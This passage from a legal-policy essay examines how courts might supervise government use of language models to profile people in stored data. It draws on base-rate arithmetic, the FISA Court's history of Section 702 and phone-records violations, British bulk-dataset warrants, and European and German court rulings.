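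Kerr's defense of reverse warrants does not extend easily to a request that a language model find likely fraudsters. "A digital filter is dumb," he writes, meaning that it checks for a match as a lock checks for the right key. The model has no fixed key to check for. Kerr also says that warrants for the contents of unknown people's accounts raise "very different constitutional concerns" from warrants for location data, and a model that profiles people will often need to read contents.

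Some AI searches avoid these problems. An agency could ask a model to find messages in which someone offers to drive missile parts to a particular airport on a particular day. The software would search by meaning, but the judge would know what it was looking for, and an analyst could check each result by reading the message. A search for "anyone who helped the engineer export missile parts" is a harder case, but it still refers to a specific crime and to people connected with the engineer.

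### Ten million people and 100 offenders

Even a model that is rarely wrong can produce a list on which nearly everyone is innocent. Suppose an agency holds records on 10 million people, 100 of whom have committed a particular fraud. If its model flags 90% of the offenders and 0.1% of everyone else, the list will contain 90 offenders and about 10,000 innocent people.

The model flags 90 of the 100 offenders. It also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900 people, which is about 10,000. The list therefore has about 10,090 names, of which 0.9% are offenders. A person on the list is more than 99% likely to be innocent, even though the model classified 99.9% of the population correctly.

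For half the flags to be right, the model could wrongly flag only 90 people. Dividing 90 by 9,999,900 gives an error rate of about 9 per million, around 110 times lower than the rate in the example. A less demanding standard would allow more errors:

| Offenders among the people flagged | Wrong flags allowed | Error rate allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 90 | 9 per million |
| 1 in 3 | 180 | 18 per million |
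| 1 in 19 | 1,620 | 162 per million |
| 1 in 112, as in the example | 10,000 | 1,000 per million |

Courts have not said which row amounts to probable cause. The Supreme Court calls it a "fluid concept" and declines to reduce it to a set of rules, so probable cause need not mean more likely than not. But 0.9% is very low for a "fair probability" in any ordinary sense. If exactly one of the 19 phones on Google's first list belonged to the robber, each had about a 5% chance of being his. By the time police asked for three names, the chance was one in three. The 0.9% for the model's list is much lower than either figure, and the agency would already have everyone's name.

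The government could correctly argue that probable cause for the first scan depends on the place officers will look, not on the guilt of everyone whose records are there. But that argument does not justify opening 10,090 people's private files one after another. In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), police had a warrant to search a bar, and the Supreme Court held that they still needed probable cause specific to each customer they searched. Kerr considers *Ybarra* irrelevant to geofences, because learning that a phone was nearby is like walking into the bar and seeing who is there. Reading a flagged person's messages is closer to searching a customer's pockets.

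The result depends heavily on how common offenders are. If 10,000 of the 10 million had committed the fraud, the same model would flag 9,000 offenders and 9,990 other people, so 47% of its flags would be right. A smaller group of possible suspects has a similar effect. In the leak investigation, with 3,000 employees and one leaker, the model would wrongly flag about three people on average and have a 90% chance of flagging the leaker, a short enough list to check by ordinary means.

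The real figures in the leak case would probably be worse. Employees who worked on the same memo and know the same reporter resemble the leaker more than strangers do, so the model would mistake them for the leaker more often. By the same calculation, geofence warrants can work because the place and time of the crime reduce millions of people to a few before anyone has to guess who did it.

### Staged warrants

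The most obvious fix is to require the agency to return to the judge before each further intrusion, as the Minnesota detective did. The first warrant would let the agency run the scan but learn only how many people the model flagged. A judge who saw that it had flagged 10,090 people could then refuse to let anyone see the names.

The agency could also run a second check before asking again. Suppose it compares the flagged people with bank records, and this keeps 90% of the remaining offenders and 1% of the innocent people on the list. The list shrinks to 81 offenders and 100 innocent people, so nearly 45% of the people on it are offenders. That may well be enough for a judge to approve a closer look.

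This arithmetic works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. Another model that reads the same misleading records may flag the same innocent people. The second check also intrudes on all 10,090 people, so the judge must find a justification for it even though 99% of them are innocent. *Miller* may remove that requirement for bank records, but not for private messages.

Kerr doubts that the Fourth Amendment allows a single warrant with several stages. Judges normally approve a search and leave officers to carry it out, and he thinks Google's procedure in effect turned a company's policy into a court order. Separate applications should avoid much of this problem, because each time the judge would decide, as usual, whether there is probable cause for a new search. Kerr himself notes that the Supreme Court in *Berger* required fresh probable cause before police could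 keep using a hidden microphone.

### Fixed criteria

A judge could require the agency to state its criteria in advance. For example, a judge can assess the description "people who received two housing payments in the same month for different addresses," and software can apply it to everyone in the same way. Such criteria would answer Jackson's objection about discretion, but they would also make the model largely unnecessary, since an ordinary database search could find the same people.

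If the agency wants the model's judgment, the warrant could instead fix the version of the model, the exact prompt, the records it may read and the score above which it flags someone. Officials then could not reword the prompt until it flagged a person they disliked. In the spirit of *Karo*, the judge would approve a specific method even though nobody could say in advance whom it would flag.

These limits control the officials better than they control the model. The judge would know which software made the choice but not why it chose anyone, and a fixed method can still have a high error rate. Such a warrant might meet the particularity requirement but lack probable cause.

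### Disclosing the error rate

An application could therefore include the model's measured error rate, an estimate of how many offenders are in the data, and the number of people the agency expects to flag. The judge needs all three, because the fraud model's 99.9% accuracy, though true, would be very misleading about the reliability of the list of flagged people if the agency reported it alone.

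Very low error rates are hard to prove. To show with 95% confidence that a model wrongly flags no more than 9 people per million, an agency would have to test it on about 333,000 innocent people without a single wrong flag. It would also need to know that they were innocent. If the crime often goes undetected, some people the agency counted as innocent would be uncaught offenders, and it might record a correct flag as an error.

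The agency could raise the score needed for a flag, but the model would then miss more offenders, as Lermen and colleagues' system found fewer people at a stricter cutoff. To make that trade-off sensibly, a judge needs figures from data like the agency's, because a model tested on forum posts may perform quite differently on tax returns.

### Deleting everyone else

A warrant could also require the agency to delete its results for the people it cleared. Kerr proposes similar limits on use, which he prefers to staged warrants. Under these limits, police could collect all the location data inside the boundary at once, but could not use what they learned about innocent people.

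For data the government already holds, the rule would have to apply to what the model produced. The agency would still have the original tax returns and messages, and it could run the model again the next day. Deletion would protect the people the agency cleared only if it covered their scores and profiles and the agency needed a new warrant to recreate them.

Immediate deletion would also prevent auditors from measuring how often the model was wrong, and prevent a defendant from showing that it had given hundreds of innocent people the same score. The judge could order the agency to remove the results from its systems and leave a sealed copy with the court until any trial is over.

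## How well the FISA Court has enforced its limits

A judge could order an agency to use one fixed version of a model, disclose its error rate and delete the results for everyone it clears. Those conditions protect people only if the agency describes its system accurately and obeys the order. The FISA Court has faced inaccurate descriptions and violations of its orders for decades, first in cases about individual suspects and later in cases about large stores of data.

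### Approval rates

Between 1979 and 2012 the court received nearly 34,000 applications for individual orders and rejected 11. These figures cover only final applications, though critics often cite them as proof that the court is a rubber stamp. Reggie Walton, then the presiding judge, told senators in 2013 that the government normally submits a draft about a week in advance. One of the court's lawyers reads it, asks questions and passes on the judge's concerns. The government can then add facts, ask for less or drop the application, and a dropped application is not counted as a rejection. The court tracked its work for three months in 2013 and found that its questions had led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters.

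Ordinary judges rarely refuse wiretaps either. From 2008 through 2012, federal and state judges turned down five of 13,593 applications in criminal cases.

Later statistics include some of the changes. In 2017 the FISA Court acted on 1,614 applications. It modified 391, denied 50 in part and denied 26 outright. It therefore changed or refused 29% of them, which suggests that it did not approve applications automatically. But some modifications are minor, and even a major one does not show that the judge had accurate facts.

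### Errors in the applications

In 2016 and 2017 the FBI applied four times to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, and a different judge approved each application. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications. An FBI lawyer later pleaded guilty to altering an email about Page's relationship with the CIA. The department also conceded that the last two applications had not established probable cause.

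The inspector general then audited 29 other applications about US persons, as Worthy News' *DOJ office finds errors in audit of FBI’s surveillance applications* reported. FBI agents are supposed to keep a file with a document supporting each fact they give the court. The bureau could not find the file for four applications, and the auditors found errors or unsupported facts in all of the other 25. By 2021 the auditors had counted more than 400 failures to follow this procedure. The department and the FBI considered only a handful of the errors material, so the Page case was probably unusual.

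Still, the inspector general found these errors, not the judges. A FISA judge reads an agent's summary, usually without the documents behind it, and the target has no lawyer there to object. If the summary relied on a language model's conclusions, the agent might not know whether it was accurate either.

### The phone-records program

The closest past test of court control over bulk data involved telephone records. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI obtain business records that were "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. In May 2006 the FISA Court accepted that nearly everyone's call records were relevant, because terrorists' calls were among them and the NSA needed the whole set to find them. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. According to the ACLU, the program covered all the major telephone companies.

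The main safeguard applied to searches. An analyst had to start with a phone number that the NSA suspected was linked to a particular terrorist group, and the suspicion had to be "reasonable, articulable," a lower standard than probable cause. The analyst could then look at that number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If everyone had 75 contacts and none overlapped, the third step alone would reach 75 × 75 × 75 numbers, or about 422,000.

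In January 2009 the government told the court that the safeguard had failed. NSA software had been comparing each day's incoming records with an "alert list" of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which had met the standard. The agency said its staff had thought the limit applied only to searches of the stored archive, not to checks on incoming records. It had also described the list to the court inaccurately. Walton concluded that the safeguard had "never functioned effectively".

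The NSA's staff did not treat an automatic comparison as a search, and the judges did not know about the comparisons for more than two years. The same dispute could arise over a language model that scores Section 702 messages as they arrive.

Walton let the program continue, but from March to September 2009 the NSA needed the court's approval for each number it wanted to search, except in an emergency. The court then returned those decisions to the agency. In February 2014, after Edward Snowden had disclosed the program and President Obama had asked for the change, the court again took over approving the numbers. Obama also cut the permitted steps from three to two.

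According to official statistics, judges approved 161 search terms in 2014, compared with 423 that the NSA approved itself in 2013. Judges could clearly handle that workload. The drop may also mean that their review discouraged weak requests, although by 2014 the agency had other reasons to be cautious, since the program was facing public criticism.

### What ended it

By July 2013, 14 judges had approved the program on 34 occasions. The court did not write a full opinion explaining its reading of "relevant" until the following month. In May 2015, in a case the ACLU had brought, the Second Circuit held that the statute did not authorize the program. It called the government's idea of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted" and did not decide the constitutional question.

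Unlike the FISA Court in its early reviews, the Second Circuit heard from an opponent of the program. That probably helped, but it did not guarantee the result, because a trial judge who heard the same parties had upheld the program in 2013.

Congress ended bulk collection with the USA Freedom Act of 2015 and, according to the EFF, also clearly intended to stop the FISA Court from keeping its decisions secret. Under the Act, phone companies kept the records, and a judge had to approve each search term before the NSA could obtain records up to two steps away from that term. In 2018 the agency received about 434 million call records under orders with 11 targets. That figure counts calls and includes duplicates, so the number of people was much smaller. Even so, judicial approval of the search terms only loosely limited how much data the agency received.

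In 2018 the NSA deleted the call records it had collected since 2015, because phone companies had sent some that it had no authority to receive. It stopped the program in early 2019, and the legal authority for it expired in 2020.

This history supports the practical case for having judges approve searches about known people. It offers less support for having them approve searches that name nobody, because the judges needed a phone number and a reason to suspect it before approving a search.

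### The first decade of Section 702

The court has sometimes forced the government to restrict its surveillance. In 2011 Judge John Bates found that one kind of Section 702 collection was acquiring tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year, and that the NSA's rules for handling them were unconstitutional. The NSA's revised rules barred analysts from searching that data for information about Americans. In October 2016 the government disclosed that analysts had broken this rule far more often than it had reported. The court delayed its yearly approval of the program, and in 2017 the NSA stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target.

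That was a real loss for the agency, but it came five years after the court tried a narrower rule that analysts did not follow.

The FBI's searches then became the main problem. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) traces the rise in improper searches to about 2016. Justice Department reviewers thought many came from "fundamental misunderstandings" of the rules. Because agents could run searches in batches, a single bad decision could produce thousands of violations. In March 2017 the bureau ran more than 70,000 searches connected with security reviews of people who needed access to FBI buildings, according to the encyclopedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations*.

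In October 2018 the FISA Court ruled that the FBI's rules, as its staff applied them, violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment. It also objected that FBI agents, unlike staff at the other agencies, did not have to write down why they were searching for an American. The government appealed, lost on the main points and changed the rules. The court approved the revised rules in September 2019.

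But the FBI met the new requirement partly by giving agents a menu of ready-made reasons. Two years later the court doubted that choosing from a menu amounted to a written statement of facts. In fall 2021, three years after the court's original ruling, the bureau made agents type their own explanations.

### Protesters, donors and a judge

The worst known searches took place while the court was trying to fix the system. In 2020 FBI agents searched for 133 people arrested during that summer's protests and civil unrest. They also searched for people suspected of taking part in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, for members of Congress, and for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The person who ran the donor search said the campaign was a target of foreign influence, but Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of the search terms had enough of a foreign connection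 to meet the standard. In October 2022 an FBI employee searched for a state judge who had complained to the bureau about a police chief.

The encyclopedia article puts the total number of improper searches in the peak period, 2020 and early 2021, at more than 278,000.

Some of the people who ran these searches did not know they were looking at intercepted messages. Until mid-2021, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, the FBI's systems included Section 702 data in a search unless the user chose to leave it out. The FBI had designed them that way so agents would not miss a threat. Changing the default prevented many violations without requiring a judge's decision, which suggests that a search tool's design can matter as much as the legal standard for using it.

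In September 2021 the court called the problems "substantial and persistent" and the FBI's reading of the standard "unreasonably lenient", but it still let the searches continue. Lawfare describes a similar pattern in an earlier set of opinions, in which the court described repeated violations but ultimately approved the program each time.

### The court-order rule that the FBI never used

Congress had already tried something close to a warrant rule. From January 2018, the FBI needed a FISA Court order based on probable cause before it opened the results of certain searches for information about Americans. The rule covered searches made only to find evidence of a crime, in criminal investigations unrelated to national security.

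The FBI never applied for a court order. The Justice Department reported several cases in which agents had opened search results without one. It also reported that, over one three-month period, the bureau had run no searches for Americans solely to find evidence of crime. The court wrote that this "strains credulity". In 2024 Congress replaced the order requirement with the present ban on most such searches.

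The rule was narrow, and defenders of the FBI could say it covered few cases, but the reported violations show that it covered some. Whether it applied depended largely on an agent's own account of the purpose of a search, and the court could refuse permission only if someone applied for it.

Current warrant proposals usually depend on whether a search term identifies an American. Auditors can check this more easily than an agent's purpose, at least when the agent types a name or number rather than an open-ended prompt.

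### Counting the searches

The FBI's reported searches for Americans fell sharply after these changes. ODNI's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) gives the official counts:

| Year | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The 2025 figure comes from a letter to Congress that Nextgov/FCW obtained and reported in *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). Despite that rise, the count was 94% lower than in 2022.

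These numbers include only searches that the FBI recognized and labeled as searches for Americans. Reviewers found more than 60,000 mislabeled searches in 2021, and over 90% of them were searches for Americans that staff had failed to label as such. By late 2024 this error was much less common. One quarterly report listed 2,275 searches for Americans and another 56 that staff had mislabeled as searches for non-Americans. Including those 56 would increase the total by about 2.5%.

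Searches that the FBI did not recognize as searches at all leave a larger gap, and nobody can estimate its size.

### The FBI's filter

A filter that listed a target's contacts caused that gap. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court called the filter the "Advanced Filter Function" in its March 2025 opinion. An agent selected a case file or a target's account from a menu or with a search bar. The list sometimes showed how many times each contact appeared in the results.

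With the engineer's account, an agent could have selected the Ohio student from the list and read the student's messages without typing a name. This might have felt to the agent like sorting an inbox by sender.

In February 2025 the Justice Department told the court why using the filter counted as a search. When an agent selected a participant, the software ran that person's account as a search term against the raw messages, rather than just rearranging the results of an earlier search. The department's conclusion fits the statutory definition of a query, which does not require anyone to type the term.

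The department did not have the data to check whether past searches had been proper. On March 18, 2025, eight days after a letter about the FBI's decision to switch the filter off, the court approved another year of Section 702. It found that the agencies were likely to follow their rules, although nobody could tell it how often agents had used the filter to read Americans' messages or whether they had good reasons.

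Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) calls the true number of searches in 2024 "unknown and likely unknowable". The same is true of earlier years, because agents had used the filter since 2014. The reported decline is still roughly right if agents used the filter about as often every year, but it overstates the real one if they used it more as ordinary searches became more trouble.

The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, notes that the FBI now records and restricts use of such a tool as if it were several separate searches. That should make future counts more complete, but it cannot correct past ones.

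### Mistakes in software

The March 2025 opinion also describes failures that agents largely did not intend. A coding error in a November 2020 update stopped an FBI system from automatically deleting emails and chats without attachments. The system kept about 72 million items too long, including some from individual FISA orders. Staff opened 130,514 items after their deletion dates, and the FBI passed on information from such items 193 times.

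Another fault involved FBI software that automatically labeled intercepted messages. The deletion software could treat a labeled message as one that a person had reviewed, and so keep it past the usual five years. One alert labeled messages "empty" when their headers still contained information. The FBI turned off that alert in October 2024 but could not tell which labels came from people and which came from software. The court thought the amount of information involved was probably small. A language model that labels every message could cause the same confusion on a much larger scale.

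One NSA system could automatically search Section 702 data for phone numbers and accounts that the agency had targeted under Executive Order 12333, which defines foreign intelligence more broadly than FISA does. Analysts did not confirm that each search met the Section 702 standard. The government argued that NSA policy made the two definitions equivalent in practice, and that suspending the automatic searches would "significantly degrade" its intelligence. The court found that the evidence did not fully support the first argument and asked for more evidence, but it left the system running.

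Throughout the opinion, the court usually responded to problems by requiring another report. That is reasonable when a fault affects a few messages, but it gives an agency little reason to stop using a questionable tool while the court waits for answers.

### The secret opinion of March 2026

On March 17, 2026, the court ruled on filters again. The opinion is still secret, so the public knows it mainly through press reports and comments from senators who have read it. VPNLab.io's *Senators say the Trump administration is illegally hiding a FISA court ruling* (2026) summarizes reporting by WIRED and the New York Times. The court reportedly found that tools used to narrow intercepted data to an American's messages carry out searches of Americans. Analysts had used them without the approvals, reasons or records that the law requires. The court required the agencies to rebuild the tools but let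 collection continue until March 17, 2027.

The Brennan Center, also citing press reports, says that the FBI had been using a second filter, apparently with the Justice Department's approval, and that the NSA and CIA used similar ones. It concludes that all three agencies' 2025 search counts are incomplete. The Brennan Center campaigns for a warrant requirement, but its conclusion follows if the reports are right, because the agencies could not have counted searches they did not recognize as searches.

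The Justice Department is appealing the parts of the ruling that limit the filters, according to VPNLab.io. The department may sincerely believe that some of these filters only sort results. Wyden (2026) wrote to colleagues in June that the opinion describes "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights, and put the details in a separate classified letter.

If the reports are accurate, the 2026 ruling is the best recent evidence that the court can act as an independent check. The court mostly accepted the Justice Department's own finding about the first filter in 2025, but a year later it seems to have rejected the department's view and required changes at several agencies. However, the court ruled after the tools were in use, and it renewed the program in the same ruling.

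The government has not yet released the opinion, although the 180-day deadline for doing so passed on September 13, as Baratta reported. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, wrote on May 1 asking for its release by May 15. In July Todd Blanche, who is now Attorney General, answered "Yes" when asked in writing whether he would declassify it by the legal deadline. In October Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff accused the administration of breaking the law and demanded an explanation by November 6. The opinion was still unpublished when EPIC sued for it on November 24.

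Congress has therefore been debating whether to restore Section 702 while most Americans cannot read what the court found wrong with it.

### What the compliance rates can prove

The government's main answer to this history is that its staff now almost always follow the rules. ODNI reports 98.9% compliance for FBI searches about Americans, and VPNLab.io reports that the inspector general's 2025 review found 98.6%. An earlier FBI audit, reported by HSToday in 2023, found 96% compliance for the bureau's FISA searches, up 14 percentage points from before the reforms. MLex's *PCLOB says FISA reforms creating positive privacy, civil liberties effects* (2026) cites a compliance rate above 99.8%, but that figure is for choosing foreign targets, not for searches.

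| Reported rate | What it supports | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| 96%, FBI audit | Agents followed the rules more often after the 2021–2022 reforms | Whether an outside auditor would agree |
| 98.6%, inspector general | Reviewers found few violations in the first year of the 2024 law | Whether the improvement will last |
| 98.9%, ODNI | Most searches that the FBI labeled as about Americans met the standard | How agents used tools that the FBI did not count |
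| Above 99.8%, targeting | Agencies rarely break the rules when choosing foreigners to monitor | Anything about later searches for Americans |

A small number of missing searches could change the 98.9% figure a lot. A 98.9% compliance rate across the 7,413 searches reported for 2025 implies about 82 violations. If agents had also run 1,000 searches through filters without the required reasons or approvals, there would be about 1,082 violations in 8,413 searches, and compliance would be about 87%. The real number of filter searches could be far lower or far higher than 1,000.

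An average failure rate can also hide a much higher rate in one office. The March 2025 opinion reports that 171 of 19,364 audited searches in 17 FBI field divisions, or 0.9%, failed the standard, but the rate in one division was 11.6%. All these rates measure whether agents followed the FBI's current rules, and a search can comply with those rules even if no judge would have found probable cause for it.

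Compliance has still improved. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that the widespread improper searches of a few years earlier seemed to have stopped, and that most recent violations were administrative mistakes such as typing errors. It also argued that the old abuses came to light because people were checking. This is a fair point, since an agency with no auditors would report no violations. But the auditors missed the filter for about ten years, and the number of violations they detected doesn't show how many others they missed.

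The court relies heavily on those auditors. Its rules require the Justice Department to report violations, and it has no investigators of its own inside the FBI. The bureau created an internal audit office in 2020, partly in response to these problems. The inspector general found that the office had consistently had more than a dozen vacancies. In March 2025 the FBI told the office's staff that it would become part of another division and lose its assistant director. The office's head resigned the next month.

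## How courts in Europe have treated bulk analysis

In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) includes both the judges who approve surveillance and the inspectors who check it afterwards. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) records 393 inspections in 2024, 36 of them at the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence. The judges also decide whether an agency may keep a whole dataset about people who are mostly not under suspicion.

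British experience therefore helps show whether that kind of approval is useful. Germany's Constitutional Court has addressed whether analyzing lawfully stored data is an intrusion in its own right, a question American courts have left open.

### British warrants for whole data sets

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 defines a bulk personal dataset as a set of personal data, held electronically for analysis, in which most people are not of interest to the intelligence services and are unlikely to become so. IPCO's examples are an electoral roll and a telephone directory. An agency needs a warrant to keep or examine such a dataset, even if it bought the data or another department handed it over. Data that an agency intercepts falls under other parts of the act.

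A class warrant covers a category of data sets, such as travel records, and a specific warrant covers one data set. The application must describe the class or data set and list the "operational purposes" for which analysts may examine it. An agency cannot use a class warrant for health records, data sets with a substantial proportion of other sensitive data, or data sets that raise new or contentious issues. It can keep health records only in exceptional and compelling circumstances.

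A minister must first find that keeping and examining the data is necessary, usually for national security or to fight serious crime, that it is proportionate, and that the agency will store the data securely. A judicial commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, then reviews the minister's conclusions using the principles that courts apply to government decisions. The main issue is therefore whether the minister acted lawfully and reasonably, not whether the commissioner would have made the same choice. A warrant now lasts 12 months, twice as long as before 2024.

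After that, analysts can generally search the data without going back to a judge. Each search must serve a listed purpose and be necessary and proportionate. This system resembles American program approval, but it also covers purchased data, and the judge considers what is in the data set.

The list of purposes may not restrict analysts much. IPCO reports that the agencies rely on the full range of purposes in the vast majority of their bulk warrants. A judge who approves such a warrant has not narrowed what analysts may look for. IPCO has been discussing with the government whether the list for bulk interception should be more specific.

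### Refusals and errors

In 2024 the judicial commissioners refused one of the 90 class warrants they considered and approved all 69 specific warrants. One refusal in 159 resembles the FISA Court's record on individual orders, and it has the same weakness as evidence. Across all surveillance powers, the commissioners asked for clarification in 93 cases that year and then approved most of those applications, some after revision.

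The agencies reported 120 errors involving bulk personal datasets in 2024. MI5, the domestic security service, accounted for 113 of them, up from 43 the year before. IPCO attributes the rise to stricter auditing of the reasons staff give for examining the data, and says most of the errors were mistyped details of a person, phone number or account. The increase therefore probably reflects better checking.

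IPCO found no "serious" errors in 2024 under any of the powers it oversees. An error is serious if it caused someone significant harm and telling that person is in the public interest. IPCO counted four serious errors for 2025, according to EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026).

The 2025 report also describes a failure of analysis at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, according to *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* (Martin, 2026). GCHQ looks for previously unknown suspects through a process called target discovery, which typically uses records of who contacted whom. One internet application worked in an unusual way that made this method unreliable. GCHQ did not know this and wrongly linked innocent people to terrorism. Officers stopped five people at ports or airports, detained them, copied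 their devices and took their biometrics.

IPCO thought GCHQ could not have foreseen the problem. A judge reading a warrant application is unlikely to have foreseen it either, because the inference could be wrong even if the data was accurate and the purpose proper. Checking each result against other evidence before a stop might have helped.

### The lighter rules for less private data

Since October 2024, agencies have had an easier way to keep data in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. The official commentary on the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* notes that Parliament changed a heading in the older law from "requirement for warrant" to "requirement for authorisation". To decide whether data qualifies, officials consider what kind of data it is, whether the people it describes made it public, and how widely others already know or use it.

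The head of the agency, not a minister, grants the authorization. A judicial commissioner must approve it, but can approve a category of data sets in advance. The agency may then add data sets that fit the category without asking a judge about each one. Even these lighter rules give judges a larger role than American law does when an agency buys commercial records.

Public posts, business registers and old news reports may each qualify for the lighter rules, but a language model could combine them to infer someone's religion or illness. In its draft guidance, the government said that the intended use of a data set, such as building and testing machine learning models, could be relevant to the privacy test. IPCO agreed that use was relevant, but warned that training a model "might actually suggest the contrary" of a low expectation of privacy, depending on the model's purpose. It also raised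 concerns about how the agencies had defined their first draft categories.

The campaign group Privacy International argues in *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice* that the draft guidance leaves too much room for arbitrary decisions. Its November 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, concludes that British agencies are probably using AI for tasks such as summarizing and profiling, and that the 2016 act leaves serious gaps. IPCO's inspectors have begun to ask about AI that analyzes data obtained under the act, including AI features built into ordinary office software.

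A third set of rules covers data sets that an agency searches on someone else's computers. Searching them requires approval from both a minister and a judge, but IPCO expects trouble auditing the searches. The agency may be unable to keep a log on those computers, or may not want to leave a record of whom it is interested in.

### What MI5 did not tell the judges

British approval failed its most important public test because the people giving it did not know how MI5 was handling the data. Agencies must review the data they hold and delete what they no longer need, but MI5 did not do this properly in parts of its computer systems. According to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2023), MI5 conceded that it had broken these rules between 2016 and 2019 and should have told IPCO.

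In 2019 Sir Adrian Fulford, then the commissioner, wrote that he could not reconcile what MI5 had told the judicial commissioners about its safeguards with what MI5 had long known. Two campaign groups, Liberty and Privacy International, took the matter to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance. The case concerned bulk personal datasets and bulk records of people's communications.

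In January 2023 the tribunal found "very serious failings" going back to 2014 (New Law Journal, *Spies under fire for secret surveillance*, 2023). It also found that successive home secretaries had overlooked signs of the breaches and unlawfully kept signing MI5's warrants. But it refused to cancel any warrants or order MI5 to delete data, and it rejected the groups' wider challenge to the law's safeguards. Suella Braverman, then Home Secretary, stressed that MI5 had been entitled to hold the material and had kept only "some small part of it" too long (Euronews, 2023).

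That defense understates the problem. A minister may approve a data set only if satisfied with how the agency will store and protect it, and the judges had relied on the same assurances. As with the FBI's filter, judges had approved a system that differed from the one in use. A later Investigatory Powers Tribunal document records that MI5 had also breached its duty of candor to the tribunal over how it handled data, and that Privacy International asked for rulings from 2016 and 2018 to be reopened.

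IPCO's own inspectors did not protect it from this, because inspectors also need to know where to look. They may meet resistance too. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary refused to give the commissioner certain documents, the first such refusal by any public authority, and released them only in September 2024. In July 2026 the government planned tighter oversight of MI5 after a report found that the agency had misled courts in an unrelated case about a neo-Nazi informant, according to ABC News' *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* (2026).

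### Big Brother Watch and the stages of bulk interception

The European Court of Human Rights requires checks on bulk interception both at the first approval and afterwards. *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021) concerned the older British law under which GCHQ tapped internet cables. The court accepted that countries may intercept messages in bulk, but only with "end-to-end safeguards". It described four stages of interception and treated privacy as at stake in all of them.

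| Stage | What the court expects |
|---|---|
| The agency intercepts messages and stores them briefly | Advance approval by a body independent of the government, which knows the purpose and the cables or routes involved |
| Software applies search terms | Approval that covers at least the types of search term; for terms tied to a particular person, written reasons and a separate internal check beforehand |
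| Analysts examine the results | A fresh assessment of whether this is necessary and proportionate, under clear rules |
| The agency keeps, uses or shares what it found | Limits on storage, rules on deletion, and precautions before passing material to others |

An independent authority must supervise the whole process, and people must have an effective way to complain afterwards, even if nobody has told them about the surveillance.

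The old British law failed in three ways. A minister, rather than an independent body, approved the warrants, the applications did not identify the types of search term, and staff could use terms tied to individuals without prior internal approval. The court separately found that the law did too little to protect journalists' confidential material.

Britain had already added judicial commissioners by then, and in 2024 it began to require a commissioner's approval before an analyst searches bulk intercepted messages to find a journalist's source or confidential material. IPCO counted eight such approvals that year, and another 15 under a similar rule for data obtained by hacking in bulk. In these cases judges approved individual searches of data that an agency already held, but 23 approvals are weak evidence of how the process would handle thousands.

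*Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*, decided the same day, shows why the court wanted more than a judge's approval at the start. In Sweden, a special court had to approve bulk interception in advance. Sweden still lost, partly because its law did not require officials to consider people's privacy before sharing material with foreign partners, and partly because it lacked an effective review afterwards.

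The court's staged approach resolves part of the American dispute about when a search happens. The court held that storing personal data interferes with private life, even if the data is unreadable without a computer, and that the interference grows as the agency gets closer to examining a particular person. A judge who takes this view does not have to decide whether a search covers every message the software reads or only the emails an analyst opens.

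The weak point in the court's approach is its assumption that software would filter messages before people studied them. A language model can filter and study messages at the same time, so the profile of the Ohio student might exist before the third stage begins. Applied literally, the rules for search terms would then govern the most intrusive part of the process.

Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, who dissented in part, thought the majority had conceded far too much. He wrote that it had "opened the gates for an electronic 'Big Brother' in Europe."

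### The German ruling on police data analysis

In February 2023 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled on state laws that let police use software to analyze their own files. Police in Hesse were doing this thousands of times a year, with a system built on software from the American company Palantir. Hamburg had passed a similar law but was not using it. The police files contained data about suspects, but also witnesses, victims and people who had reported something.

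German constitutional law protects "informational self-determination", a person's right, in principle, to decide how others use their personal data. The court held that automated analysis interferes with this right for everyone whose data it uses in identifiable form, including people the police learn nothing incriminating about. In 2018 the court had similarly held that a license-plate scan interferes with a driver's rights even if it finds no match and the system deletes the reading at once.

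The 2023 ruling gave two reasons why analysis can be a serious intrusion. First, police often use data for a purpose other than the one they collected it for. Second, the analysis can itself intrude further by producing new knowledge. Suppose a woman reports a burglary and leaves her phone number. Software links the number to a car in one file and an address in another, and suggests that she belongs to a drug gang. No file contained that conclusion, and she could not have known when she called the police that her number would contribute to it.

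The German court accepted that police may use what they already know as a lead. But it thought software that can connect large numbers of records goes further, because it can come close to creating a full profile of someone. An American supporter of the collection-only view would see no difference between this software and a detective who compares two files.

The court could count all such analysis as an interference because in Germany this does not automatically mean police need a warrant. The justification instead depends on how intrusive the analysis is:

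- Analysis that can seriously intrude on people's privacy is allowed only to protect especially important interests, such as life, physical safety or liberty. Police must also have specific facts pointing to a danger that is taking shape.
- For less intrusive analysis, a less important interest or a less definite danger may be enough.
- If a statute restricts the data and the method so tightly that analysis adds little intrusion, the ordinary rules on reusing data for its original purpose can suffice.

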